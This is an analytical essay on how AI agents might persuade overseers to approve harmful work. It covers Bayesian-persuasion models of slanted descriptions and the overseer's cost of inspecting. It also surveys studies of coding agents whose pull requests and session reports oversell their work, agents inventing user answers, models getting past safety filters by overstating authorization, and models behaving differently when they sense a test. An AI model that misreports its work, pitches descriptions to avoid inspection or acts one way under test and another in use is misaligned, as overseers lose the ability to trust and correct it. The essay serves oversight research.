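In an experiment at the University of California San Diego, 70 participants read either original product reviews or summaries by a language model. They said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. However, a summary of a headlamp review left out complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port, so it changed the facts as well as the tone. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*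 reports that the researchers had also looked for extreme cases, such as negative reviews that became positive when summarized.

Such reversals are rare in ordinary summaries. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on summarizing 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. About 22% of the summaries changed the overall sentiment. But for product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and only about 1% to 2% of summaries turned a negative review positive. These models had no goal that a sale would advance, so the figures don't show how an agent seeking approval would slant its summaries.

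*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing wording alone. Participants judged whether claims were true after reading them either as originally written or in a generated style, such as emotional or sensationalist. Some styles appealed to prestige or consensus, which may itself suggest new facts. Wording affected how often participants accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on true ones. The differences between wordings appeared only among participants who said they were familiar with the topic.

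## How much an agent gains from a fixed policy of description

An AI model that writes thousands of descriptions following the same pattern can win approval for many harmful proposals, even from an overseer who knows the pattern and reasons correctly about it. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 paper of that name. The theory assumes that the sender commits to a policy of what to say in each case before learning the facts, and that the receiver knows the policy.

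### The agent's best policy

In the two-state example, 70 of every 100 proposals are safe, and the overseer approves only if she is at least 80% sure that a proposal is safe. Suppose the agent commits to calling all 70 safe proposals and h of the harmful ones "safe". When she reads "safe", the probability that the proposal is safe is then 70/(70 + h), which falls to 80% at h = 17.5. The agent therefore calls 17.5 of the 30 harmful proposals "safe" and the other 12.5 "harmful".

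Guo and Shmaya's well-calibrated agent labels this same mix "80% likely to be safe". The overseer approves all 87.5 proposals, one approved action in five is harmful, and she again does no better than if she rejected everything. The agent earns 0.875 per proposal, compared with 0.7 if the overseer had full information.

No policy can get more than 87.5% of the agent's proposals approved. The overseer's confidence must average 70% across all proposals, so if she approves a share a of them with at least 80% confidence in each, 0.8a can't exceed 0.7, and a can't exceed 0.875. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who commits to a policy gains at least as much as in any other communication game. So 87.5% is the limit for every kind of description, provided the overseer draws the right conclusions. An overseer who misjudges omissions or accepts a slanted reading may approve more.

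The agent needs to commit to its policy because, once it sees one of the 12.5 proposals it admits are harmful, it would rather call that proposal safe. Without commitment, the overseer would have no more reason to trust the label than any other unchecked claim.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants. Commitment is plausible here because the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of the investigation he chose.

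### The general method

Let v(p) be the agent's payoff when the overseer's belief is p. A policy splits her prior belief p₀ into several possible beliefs pᵢ, which occur with probabilities qᵢ. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the agent can produce any split whose average equals the prior, so its best payoff is

V(p₀) = max Σ qᵢ v(pᵢ), subject to Σ qᵢ pᵢ = p₀.

On a graph, V is the curve formed by stretching a string tightly over the top of v, a construction called concavification. In the two-state example, v is 0 for beliefs below 0.8 and 1 for beliefs of 0.8 or higher. The string rises in a straight line from the origin to the point where v jumps to 1, so V(p₀) = p₀/0.8 for any prior below the threshold, and V(0.7) = 0.875. If the overseer started above 80%, the string would lie flat on the graph, and the agent could not improve on saying nothing.

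### Approving many items at once

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies the theory to a misaligned AI agent that advises an overseer on n yes-or-no items. The agent knows which items are good and tries to get as many approved as possible. The overseer wants to judge as many items correctly as she can. Wrongly approving an item is as bad for her as wrongly rejecting one, so she approves any item that is at least 50% likely to be good.

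Let R₀ be the number of the n items that the overseer would expect to judge correctly without help. Under a policy that is best for the agent, she can expect to judge at most (n + R₀)/2 correctly, so the agent's descriptions close at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Since she can expect to get at least half the items right unaided, her expected score with the descriptions is at most 3/2 of her unaided score.

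The first step of the proof is to show a tradeoff between the overseer's accuracy and the number of items she approves. Each item earns one point if she judges it correctly and another if she approves it. A good item can earn two points, but a bad one can earn only one, because approving it is a mistake. This caps the total, so the more approvals the agent gets, the lower the limit on her accuracy.

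Yachbes and Tardos then show that the agent can always win a good number of approvals. It draws a second list of good and bad items at random from the overseer's prior and shows her both lists without revealing which is real. She considers each equally likely to be the real one, so she is willing to approve every item that is good on either list. The agent's best policy wins at least as many approvals as this one. This gives the limit on the overseer's score.

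If the items are independent, the overseer gains nothing, because the agent can keep her at the threshold for approval on each one separately. Suppose each item has a 30% chance of being good. If she rejected them all, she would be right 70% of the time. Under the agent's best policy, she approves 60% of them and is right about half of those. She rejects the other 40% and is always right about them, so her accuracy is still 70%.

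When items are correlated, the overseer learns about some items from what the agent says about others, so the agent can't always keep her at the approval threshold on all of them. In Yachbes and Tardos's example with six correlated items, her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, and the agent wins five approvals on average. If every combination of good and bad items is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the items were independent, the ratio is at most 1 + 2η.

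These results set upper limits on the overseer's benefit but don't guarantee that she benefits at all. When several policies are equally good for the agent, Yachbes and Tardos use the one that is best for her, although the agent has no reason to prefer it. They also assume that she knows the policy. An overseer who took the agent's recommendations at face value could do worse than with no help.

### Whether a trained model is committed

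*Information Bargaining* (2025) splits commitment into three steps: the sender chooses a policy, makes it known to the receiver, and follows it. A trained model only partly completes each step.

Training fixes a model's weights before the model sees a particular proposal, and the model uses the same weights to write every description. However, each description also depends on the whole context, including the instructions and the overseer's earlier questions. A model might describe harmful changes frankly to an overseer who asks about details and call them routine for one who doesn't. A pattern measured across all overseers may therefore not match how the model describes changes to any particular overseer.

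An overseer can learn the policy from past cases without inspecting the agent's weights. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, study a receiver who sees a sample of past recommendations and what turned out to be true in each case. She doesn't need to know the sender's motives, only how often each recommendation went with each outcome. But a trusted party has to certify the sample, the sender must have no influence over it, and the same policy must apply afterwards.

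The agent's best policy also becomes risky for the agent when the overseer has to learn it from a sample. Suppose she audits 100 proposals that the agent called safe, and trusts the label only if at least 80 of them were safe. If the true share is exactly 80%, the agent fails this audit about 44% of the time. At 85%, it fails less than 10% of the time, and the overseer gains about 0.2 per proposal. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) likewise finds that when a receiver has to infer the policy, policies designed for a receiver who already knows them do much worse than is possible.

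Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that a sender without commitment can get close to the commitment payoff by using one fixed policy with a receiver who learns from experience. If the receiver learns crudely, though, the sender can sometimes do much better by changing its policy over time. Suppose an overseer has correctly approved 100 proposals labelled safe and judges the label by its average record. An agent that then began to call every harmful proposal safe could get 25 of them approved in a row before that average fell to her threshold of 80%. A model update can cause such a change without anyone intending it, so the overseer should start a new record with each version.

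Finally, the agent has to follow the policy even when it would gain from breaking it. A model that only reproduces a learned pattern doesn't reconsider it for each proposal, so it may follow the policy more reliably than a person keeps a promise. But further training on approval would gradually remove the pattern, because admitting that a proposal is harmful scores worse than calling it safe. Commitment is more plausible if developers keep or discard whole models based on their audited records.

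A model that can tell when someone is testing it may follow one policy in audits and another in real use. This is a realistic concern, because the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed its behaviour according to what it believed about its grader. If a model did switch policies, Zhang and Li's method would fail, because the certified sample would come from the audit policy.

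Partial commitment can still be worth a lot to the agent. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender whose announced policy binds it only with some probability. In the two-state example, suppose the agent calls every proposal safe whenever it isn't bound. If it is bound at least 5/12 of the time (about 42%), it can offset this by being more honest when it is bound, and still get 87.5% of proposals approved. Just below that level, even complete honesty when bound is not enough, and no proposals are approved.

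Weaker commitment can also help the receiver. In the main example of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a national leader commissions a central bank report to attract a firm's investment, and the firm can invest nothing, a little or a lot. If the bank always publishes the report as commissioned, the firm gains nothing from reading it. If the leader can dictate the message a third of the time, she has to commission a more informative report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If she can dictate it any more often, the report becomes useless to both her and the firm.

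Monitoring might hold an agent to its policy, but checking only how often it uses each label would reveal little. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) consider a receiver who can make only this kind of check. A sender that cares only about approval gains nothing by tampering in ways the check would miss, because any change that keeps the frequencies the same wins the same number of approvals. But an agent that labelled 87.5% of proposals safe at random would also pass, so the overseer has to compare labels with outcomes.

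Reputation is an imperfect substitute for commitment too. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) finds that a patient sender can match the commitment payoff only if receivers monitor it perfectly and its best policy always gives the same message in the same state. The policy in the two-state example fails the second condition, because it calls some harmful proposals safe and others harmful. The published version finds that a public record of coarse summary statistics can support such policies where full public feedback often can't without punishments that reduce payoffs. A published accuracy score could therefore help an agent sustain a policy from which its overseer gains nothing.

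### Evidence in place of commitment

An agent that can produce hard evidence may not need to commit to a policy in advance. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) consider a sender who privately designs and runs tests, then chooses which results to show. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run, but the sender can't fake a result. They prove that the sender can still get the payoff it would get from committing to its best policy, in equilibrium, if it can always run at least one test and the receiver can respond to unexpected evidence in a way that is no better for the sender than the worst outcome under that policy. If the sender is an agent that wants approval, the overseer can respond this way by rejecting.

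Their construction also applies to the two-state example. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have time for one run of a test or two, and it shows a pass if it gets one. It chooses a test that every safe change passes and 46% of harmful ones pass. If the overseer knew the test had been run only once, a pass would raise her belief that the change is safe to 84%. Because she knows that a harmful change may have failed the first run and passed the second, her belief rises only to 80%, and she approves. The agent again gets 87.5% of its proposals approved, and the overseer again gains nothing.

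The agent must choose the test before it knows whether its proposal is safe. If it already knew, and could prove safety, the overseer would get full information, as in Titova and Zhang's analysis.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) identify a limit to this substitution, using a stricter definition of equilibrium than the one in Arieli and Stewart's main result. In their model, the agent runs one test in public and can then run more in private. Suppose the overseer can reject, allow a limited trial or approve in full. An agent whose public test earns a trial may run another test in private and show the result only if it earns full approval. If the overseer is uncertain enough about how many tests the agent can run, her suspicion keeps the agent below its commitment payoff. If she knows the maximum, the agent can prove it is hiding nothing by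 showing that many results.

The kind of evidence an agent can show also affects what it tries to find out. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who secretly decides how much to learn and can then prove only certain things. Suppose an agent can earn a certificate if its investigation leaves it at least 90% sure that a proposal is safe. If the overseer expected an agent with a certificate to be 95% sure, the agent could secretly investigate less thoroughly, stop at 90%, and win more approvals. The overseer therefore takes the certificate to mean that the agent is exactly 90% sure, and the agent learns just enough to earn it.

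Applied to the two-state example, Escudé's reasoning gives the following results when only one kind of certificate exists.

| What the certificate proves | Share approved | Overseer's gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% likely to be safe | 0 | 0 |
| At least 80% likely to be safe | 87.5% | 0 |
| At least 90% likely to be safe | 77.8% | 0.39 |
| Certainly safe | 70% | 0.7 |

Making more claims checkable can therefore help the agent and hurt the overseer. If a 90% certificate already exists and someone introduces an 80% one, the agent switches to the easier standard. Its approval rate rises from 77.8% to 87.5%, and the overseer's gain falls from 0.39 to zero. Escudé shows that the receiver does best when the sender can prove the best news with certainty and nothing else, because the sender then has to learn everything.

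Conclusive proof of safety is rarely available for software, but the overseer can get part of its benefit by refusing weaker certificates. If she announces that she will accept nothing below 90%, she gains 0.39 even when the 80% certificate exists. However, the model assumes learning is free. If thorough tests are expensive, a strict standard may stop the agent from proposing some safe changes.

### An experiment on commitment and evidence

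*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested how commitment and verifiability interact. The experiment assigned 384 students at New York University to be senders or receivers. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

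The sender first chose how often to send each message for each colour, and the receiver saw this plan. After learning the colour, the sender could secretly revise the plan. The computer used the original plan with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, which set the degree of commitment. In half the treatments, senders could say anything. In the others, they could only name the true colour or send a blank message.

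Theory predicts that commitment makes senders' messages more informative when they can lie and less informative when they can't, because it then lets them hide good news on purpose. A fully committed sender who can't lie can send a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. A blank then means a 50% chance of red, which is just enough for the receiver to guess red. In the two-state example, the formulas in the paper imply that an agent able to prove safety can gain from such planned silence once it is bound to its policy at least 63% of the time. Below that, the overseer gets full information.

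The table shows the correlation, over the last 10 of 25 rounds, between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect reader of the messages would make.

| Probability that the plan binds | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can't lie, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders can't lie, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Senders can lie, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

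Commitment shifted the results in both observed rows in the predicted direction. Senders also broke their plans when doing so benefited them. Among senders who could lie and whose plans bound them 80% of the time, the original plans had a correlation of 0.43 and the revised plans had a correlation of 0.02.

The ban on lying more than doubled the correlation, although it should have made no difference under full commitment. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who acted as if they had no commitment. These senders planned to send uninformative messages when they could lie and to reveal everything when they couldn't. Receivers' actual guesses showed a similar gap, with correlations of 0.68 when senders couldn't lie and 0.22 when they could.

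This is some evidence that checkable statements protect overseers better than the theory predicts, even when the sender is bound to a policy. But the students had only 25 rounds to learn how to exploit their commitment, and a model in training may make many thousands of attempts, so the students' failure to find the best policy is weak evidence that an AI agent would also miss it.

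## How accurately current AI agents describe their own work

Coding agents' descriptions of their work are unusually easy to check against records. After finishing a task, an agent often submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The pull request contains a line-by-line list of the changes and a description for the maintainer who will accept or reject them. On public projects both usually stay online, so anyone can check later whether the description was accurate.

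### Descriptions that do not match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each one on three signals: whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed, whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. The score is a weighted sum between 0 and 1:

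score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

A score below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch. If the agent describes adding tests but touched no test files, the file signal can fall to zero. That caps the score at 0.6, which is enough for a flag. If the length or task-type signal falls to zero, the score can still reach 0.7, so the description is flagged only if another signal also lowers the score.

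The program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Two of the researchers tested it by labelling 600 pull requests by hand. About 74% of the pull requests it flagged were clearly misaligned in their judgement (precision 0.742), and it found about 55% of the misaligned ones (recall 0.548).

Correcting the count of 406 for both kinds of mistake gives about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%. But the researchers drew their sample evenly across ranges of the score, so the error rates in the sample may not hold for the whole collection. The choice of method affects the count even more. An alternative that compared the meanings of the two texts flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

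A mismatch rate of about 2% would do little damage in the two-state example, where 30% of proposals are harmful. Suppose that in every 100 proposals, the agent called 1.7 harmful ones safe and described the rest accurately. The overseer would approve 71.7 proposals, 70 of them safe, and gain 0.63 per proposal out of a possible 0.7. But if only 1.5% of proposals were harmful, a mismatch rate of 1.7% would be enough to hide all of them.

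The score also misses any danger the description leaves out, such as the replaced state file in Grigorev's case, because the description doesn't name a wrong file type or task.

Two annotators then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned pull requests by type. In 45.4% of them the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, in 22.0% it understated the scope, and in 18.8% it contained placeholder or generic text. Among refactoring tasks, understated scope was the most common problem, at 40.5%. Tong's executive would face this problem if "refactor the authentication module" covered far more than she supposed. The annotators read 974 pull requests, 374 of which were selected using the score, so these shares partly reflect which kinds of misalignment the score can detect.

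### Why maintainers rejected the mismatched submissions

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Based on the figures for individual agents, this gap seems to have a more ordinary explanation than reviewers spotting misleading descriptions and rejecting them.

| Agent | Share flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% (234) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
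| Cursor | 4.5% (31) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 0.9% (2) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% (128) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 0.4% (11) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Copilot produced more than half of the flagged pull requests, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82.5% for the others, a gap of 20 points instead of 52. For Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, the difference in acceptance rates could easily be due to chance.

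Many of Copilot's flagged pull requests may have been unfinished. If an agent writes its description first and then stops working, the description covers changes that the code doesn't contain, and the maintainer rejects the pull request because the work is missing. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the list of changes isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Flagged pull requests also drew fewer comments than the others, 0.37 on average against 0.64, which is more consistent with maintainers closing abandoned work than disputing accuracy.

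The link with acceptance remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed. None of these variables measures whether the code was good, and an agent struggling with a task may well produce both bad code and a bad description, so the researchers make no causal claim. Isolating the effect of the description would require showing reviewers the same code with an accurate description and with an inaccurate one.

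### A comparison with human authors

People also write inaccurate descriptions, but the 1.7% comes with no equivalent figure for them. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) roughly compares the two, using 24,014 pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. It used a language model to turn each description and its code into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people, and three other measures also slightly favoured the agents.

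However, the comparison included only pull requests that maintainers had merged. By the mismatch score described above, only about 0.6% of accepted pull requests were clear mismatches, so this choice excludes most of the bad cases. Similarity scores are also too coarse to establish accuracy. The lowest similarity for any agent's description was 0.72, and "all tests pass" would probably score about the same as "two tests fail" because both are about tests. The result does suggest that agents describe the right subject at least as reliably as people do.

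### Overselling in real sessions

A pull request shows what an agent produced but not what it saw while working. An analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, published in August 2026, used full transcripts, which include the commands each agent ran and the output it received. The researchers counted a message as overselling if it would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports, and if the agent could easily have said something accurate instead, such as "I did not run the tests". A caveat excused a claim only if it named the specific gap.

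In SWE-chat, the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case, meaning that the false report had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or that the behaviour was blatant. In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned a blank all sixteen times. Each time, the agent invented a specific answer and saved it as the user's decision. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

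Claude Opus 5, a language model, made these judgements by following written instructions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against every severe finding and could overturn it. The researchers revised the instructions after reading cases themselves and worked hardest to avoid false alarms among the severe findings, so the 1.8% is more likely too low than too high. They found misleading omissions harder to catch than false claims, because the judge has to search the whole transcript for something the agent should have mentioned.

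The 1.8% is close to the 1.7% for pull requests only by coincidence, because the two figures use different units. A session can contain dozens of messages, and one misleading message is enough for the session to count, even if the agent later corrects it. But the 1.8% includes only severe cases.

### What training on approval rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of training on approval, rewards a wrong answer that looks right as much as a right one. Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks, and reviewers approve 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. They would then approve 54% of its work overall. If the model learned to solve 50% of its tasks, the approval rate would rise to 60%. If it still solved only 40% but learned to present its work so well that reviewers approved half of the wrong solutions, the approval rate would rise to 66%, and the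 share of approved work that is correct would fall from 67% to 55%.

Jiaxin Wen and co-authors measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reviewers had only a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or programming problem. RLHF made the models better at convincing the reviewers but no better at the tasks. Reviewers' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programming problems. Those models were far weaker than current ones, and reviewers with more time or better tools might have accepted fewer wrong answers.

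Shin (2026) argues in *The Compliance Gap* that what a model says it does will diverge from what it actually does if training rewards are based only on what it writes. In one test, the user told the model to open fifty files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but processed the files in bulk every time. Five other models also never followed the instruction by default. All six models are from earlier generations. When Shin removed the tools that allowed bulk processing, compliance rose to about 75%.

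This shows that such a gap exists, but the evidence that RLHF causes it is weaker. The six models differ in many ways besides how their developers rewarded them, and they may take shortcuts mainly because shortcuts are available. Compliance also varied by task, from 97% for keeping an audit trail to 4% for masking personal data. Shin attributes this variation to differences in which explanations training rewards, but the tasks also differ in how much effort a shortcut saves.

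Shin also claims to prove that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show that a reader can learn no more about the model's actions than the text contains. This makes detection impossible only if the model would write the same thing whatever it had done. The experiment is more persuasive. Nine people who read only the models' replies failed to identify any of the fifteen sessions in which the model had followed the instruction, though the log of tool calls would have shown it in each case.

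Maintainers rejected most of the pull requests with crude mismatches, which suggests that a coding agent trained on acceptance would learn to stop claiming tests that plainly don't exist. It would learn nothing from errors that maintainers missed, or would learn to repeat them. The separate reward for confessions avoids this problem.

### What developers report about their models

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, found that the model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task or to invent inputs it had not received. Under pressure, though, it was less honest than other recent Claude models, and it more often agreed to assert something it knew to be false when a developer instructed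 it to and the harm seemed low.

The card also reports that Anthropic, while monitoring its staff's use of the model, found cases in which the model got around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. An overseer who reads an overstated claim of authorization can compare it with her memory, but an automated permission check may have nothing to compare it with.

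The earlier Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the even older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to an agency's summary of the system card (Digital Applied, 2026). The improvement is large, but neither figure is likely to reflect everyday use. A rate of 65% probably comes from situations designed to tempt a model into hiding something.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also overrates its work in some fields. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its card on a biology exercise in which the model exaggerated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that the model sometimes stops coding tasks early and closes with a list of what remains. Such a list accurately reports that the job is incomplete, and an overseer can act on it.

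Models that recognize tests make all these results harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, highlights a finding in the 5.2 card based on the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema notes that the card gives little indication of how the model would have behaved if it had not thought it was being tested, so the model could be more honest in tests than in ordinary use, by an unknown amount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

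### Telling mistakes from strategy

An agent may falsely report success because it misread a log, because it expects the false report to be better received, or because training left it with a habit of reporting success even when this serves no purpose. Better tools can prevent misreadings, but a habit has to be trained away, and an agent that misreports strategically may behave well whenever it expects someone to check.

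Pull requests don't show what the agent knew or expected to gain, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart. If a description mentions a test file that isn't there, the agent might have lied, or it might have failed to save its last change. The direction of the errors is a weak clue, since honest mistakes should make the work look worse about as often as they make it look better. Claiming changes that don't exist makes the agent's work look better, but leaving in placeholder text gains it nothing, and an agent that understates the scope of its changes could be hiding something or just being careless.

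Session transcripts are more useful because they show what information had reached the agent, and sometimes its reasoning. If an agent reads a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, the false report can't be due to missing information. Yet even the case of the sixteen blank answers does not look like deliberate deceit, because the agent also wrote in its private reasoning that the user had made each choice. It seems to have misled itself as well as the user. Reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning.

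The best evidence that an agent is acting strategically comes from changing what it expects without changing the task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative test in which models were given a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1's cheating therefore looks more like a habit, whereas Fable 5.2 adjusted to its circumstances. However, Fable 5.2 may have read the extra line as a hint about what the user wanted.

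That test counted only shortcuts, but peralice also came across false reports. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the explanations gave slightly different numbers than the code did, and the difference changed what the solution did. To find out whether the model misreported the numbers strategically, a tester could repeat the tasks with and without a warning that someone will compare the explanation with the code.

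## The cost of checking and the habit of approving

An overseer can catch a false explanation by comparing it with the code, but the comparison takes time, and she may have a hundred other requests to answer that day. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and their aims are reasonably close, she is better off approving whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority.

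In their model, the possible projects look alike at first, and some of them would be very bad for her, so she would never pick one blindly. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and her subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he proposes the one he likes best, and it is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

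EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The benefit of being informed is therefore (1 − eα)B. If e and α are both 0.5, this is 0.75B, but if both are 0.9, it is only 0.19B. The more capable and better aligned the subordinate is, the less reason she has to look for herself. Passi and Singh similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an AI agent that usually works correctly can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

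Aghion and Tirole list several other conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including overload and urgent decisions, both of which are common when people supervise AI agents. They also see a benefit in this shift, because a subordinate works harder to find good projects if his superior is unlikely to overrule him. An AI agent may not respond this way, since its effort depends on how its developer trained it.

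### When the overseer can pay to look

The two-state example shows how much the option of checking is worth. Suppose the overseer can inspect the record at a cost of k, in the units in which approving a safe proposal is worth 1, and that an inspection always reveals whether the proposal is safe. If she believes it is safe with probability p, approving without looking is worth 5p − 4. Inspecting it and approving only if it is safe is worth p − k. Inspection is the better of the two when

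p − k > 5p − 4, or p < 1 − k/4.

Now suppose the agent commits to a rule for describing its proposals, as in Bayesian persuasion. It gains 1 from every approval, but an inspection would stop its harmful proposals. It therefore does best by making the overseer just confident enough not to inspect. After reading "safe", she must be at least 1 − k/4 sure that the proposal is safe. The agent labels every safe proposal "safe", along with as many harmful ones as this threshold allows, so she approves a share 0.7/(1 − k/4) of all proposals.

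At that level of confidence, approving and inspecting are equally good for her, so each approval is worth (1 − k/4) − k. Multiplying this by the share she approves gives her average gain:

0.7 − 0.7k/(1 − k/4), for k up to 0.8.

| Cost of inspecting | Confidence she needs | Share approved | Her gain per proposal | Her gain if she inspected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.75% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
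| 0.2 | 95% | 73.7% | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 77.8% | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 85% | 82.4% | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 87.5% | 0 | −0.1 |

If inspection costs 0.2, the agent gets about 4 harmful proposals in every hundred past the overseer, compared with 17.5 if she can't inspect. She gains 0.55 per proposal without ever inspecting. If inspection costs 0.8 or more, her threat to inspect isn't credible and she gains nothing.

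The threat of inspection also has to be real, because a model trained on approvals responds to what overseers actually do. If they never inspect, training gives it no incentive to keep them 95% sure. A good policy makes inspection unnecessary, so an overseer could lose the habit of inspecting and not notice that the descriptions had got worse. Inspecting a few proposals at random would help prevent this.

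If the agent isn't committed to a policy, the threat of inspection alone is not enough. If the overseer approved proposals without looking, the agent would call every harmful one safe. For inspection costs k up to 0.7, in the simplest equilibrium the agent calls everything safe, and the overseer inspects everything and gains 0.7 − k, as in the last column of the table.

A careless inspection protects her much less. Suppose an inspection still lowers her payoff by 0.2 but finds only half of the harmful proposals. The agent then does better by inviting inspections than by avoiding them. It can call about 95 of every 100 proposals safe, including 25 harmful ones, and she will still be just willing to inspect. She catches half of the harmful ones and approves the rest. The harm she lets through and the losses from inspecting together cancel her gains from the safe proposals.

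Checking an agent's answer can miss a problem in how the agent reached it. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to work out the average speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average across the flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. Its speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. That kind of review can take a long time. In another system Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour.

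Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, study the general problem of persuading a receiver who can gather her own information at a cost. They show that it can be solved as ordinary persuasion with the added constraint that the receiver never gathers any. Her option to gather information hurts the sender and, more surprisingly, can also leave the receiver worse off.

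This can happen if she has a third option, but not in the two-state example, where easier inspection always helps her. Suppose only 12 of every 100 proposals are safe. She gains 1 from fully approving a safe proposal and loses 1 from fully approving a harmful one. With a limited trial, she gains 0.4 if the proposal is safe and loses 0.1 if it is harmful. The agent values full approval at 1 and a trial at 0.3. If she can't inspect, the agent does best to recommend 20 proposals for full approval, including all 12 safe ones, and she gains 4. If she can inspect, and each inspection reduces her gain by 0.25, she would inspect those 20, and the agent would have to cut the list to 16 to prevent it. The agent does better to recommend 60 proposals for a trial, from which she gains nothing, so being able to inspect leaves her worse off by 4.

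### Spending a single check well

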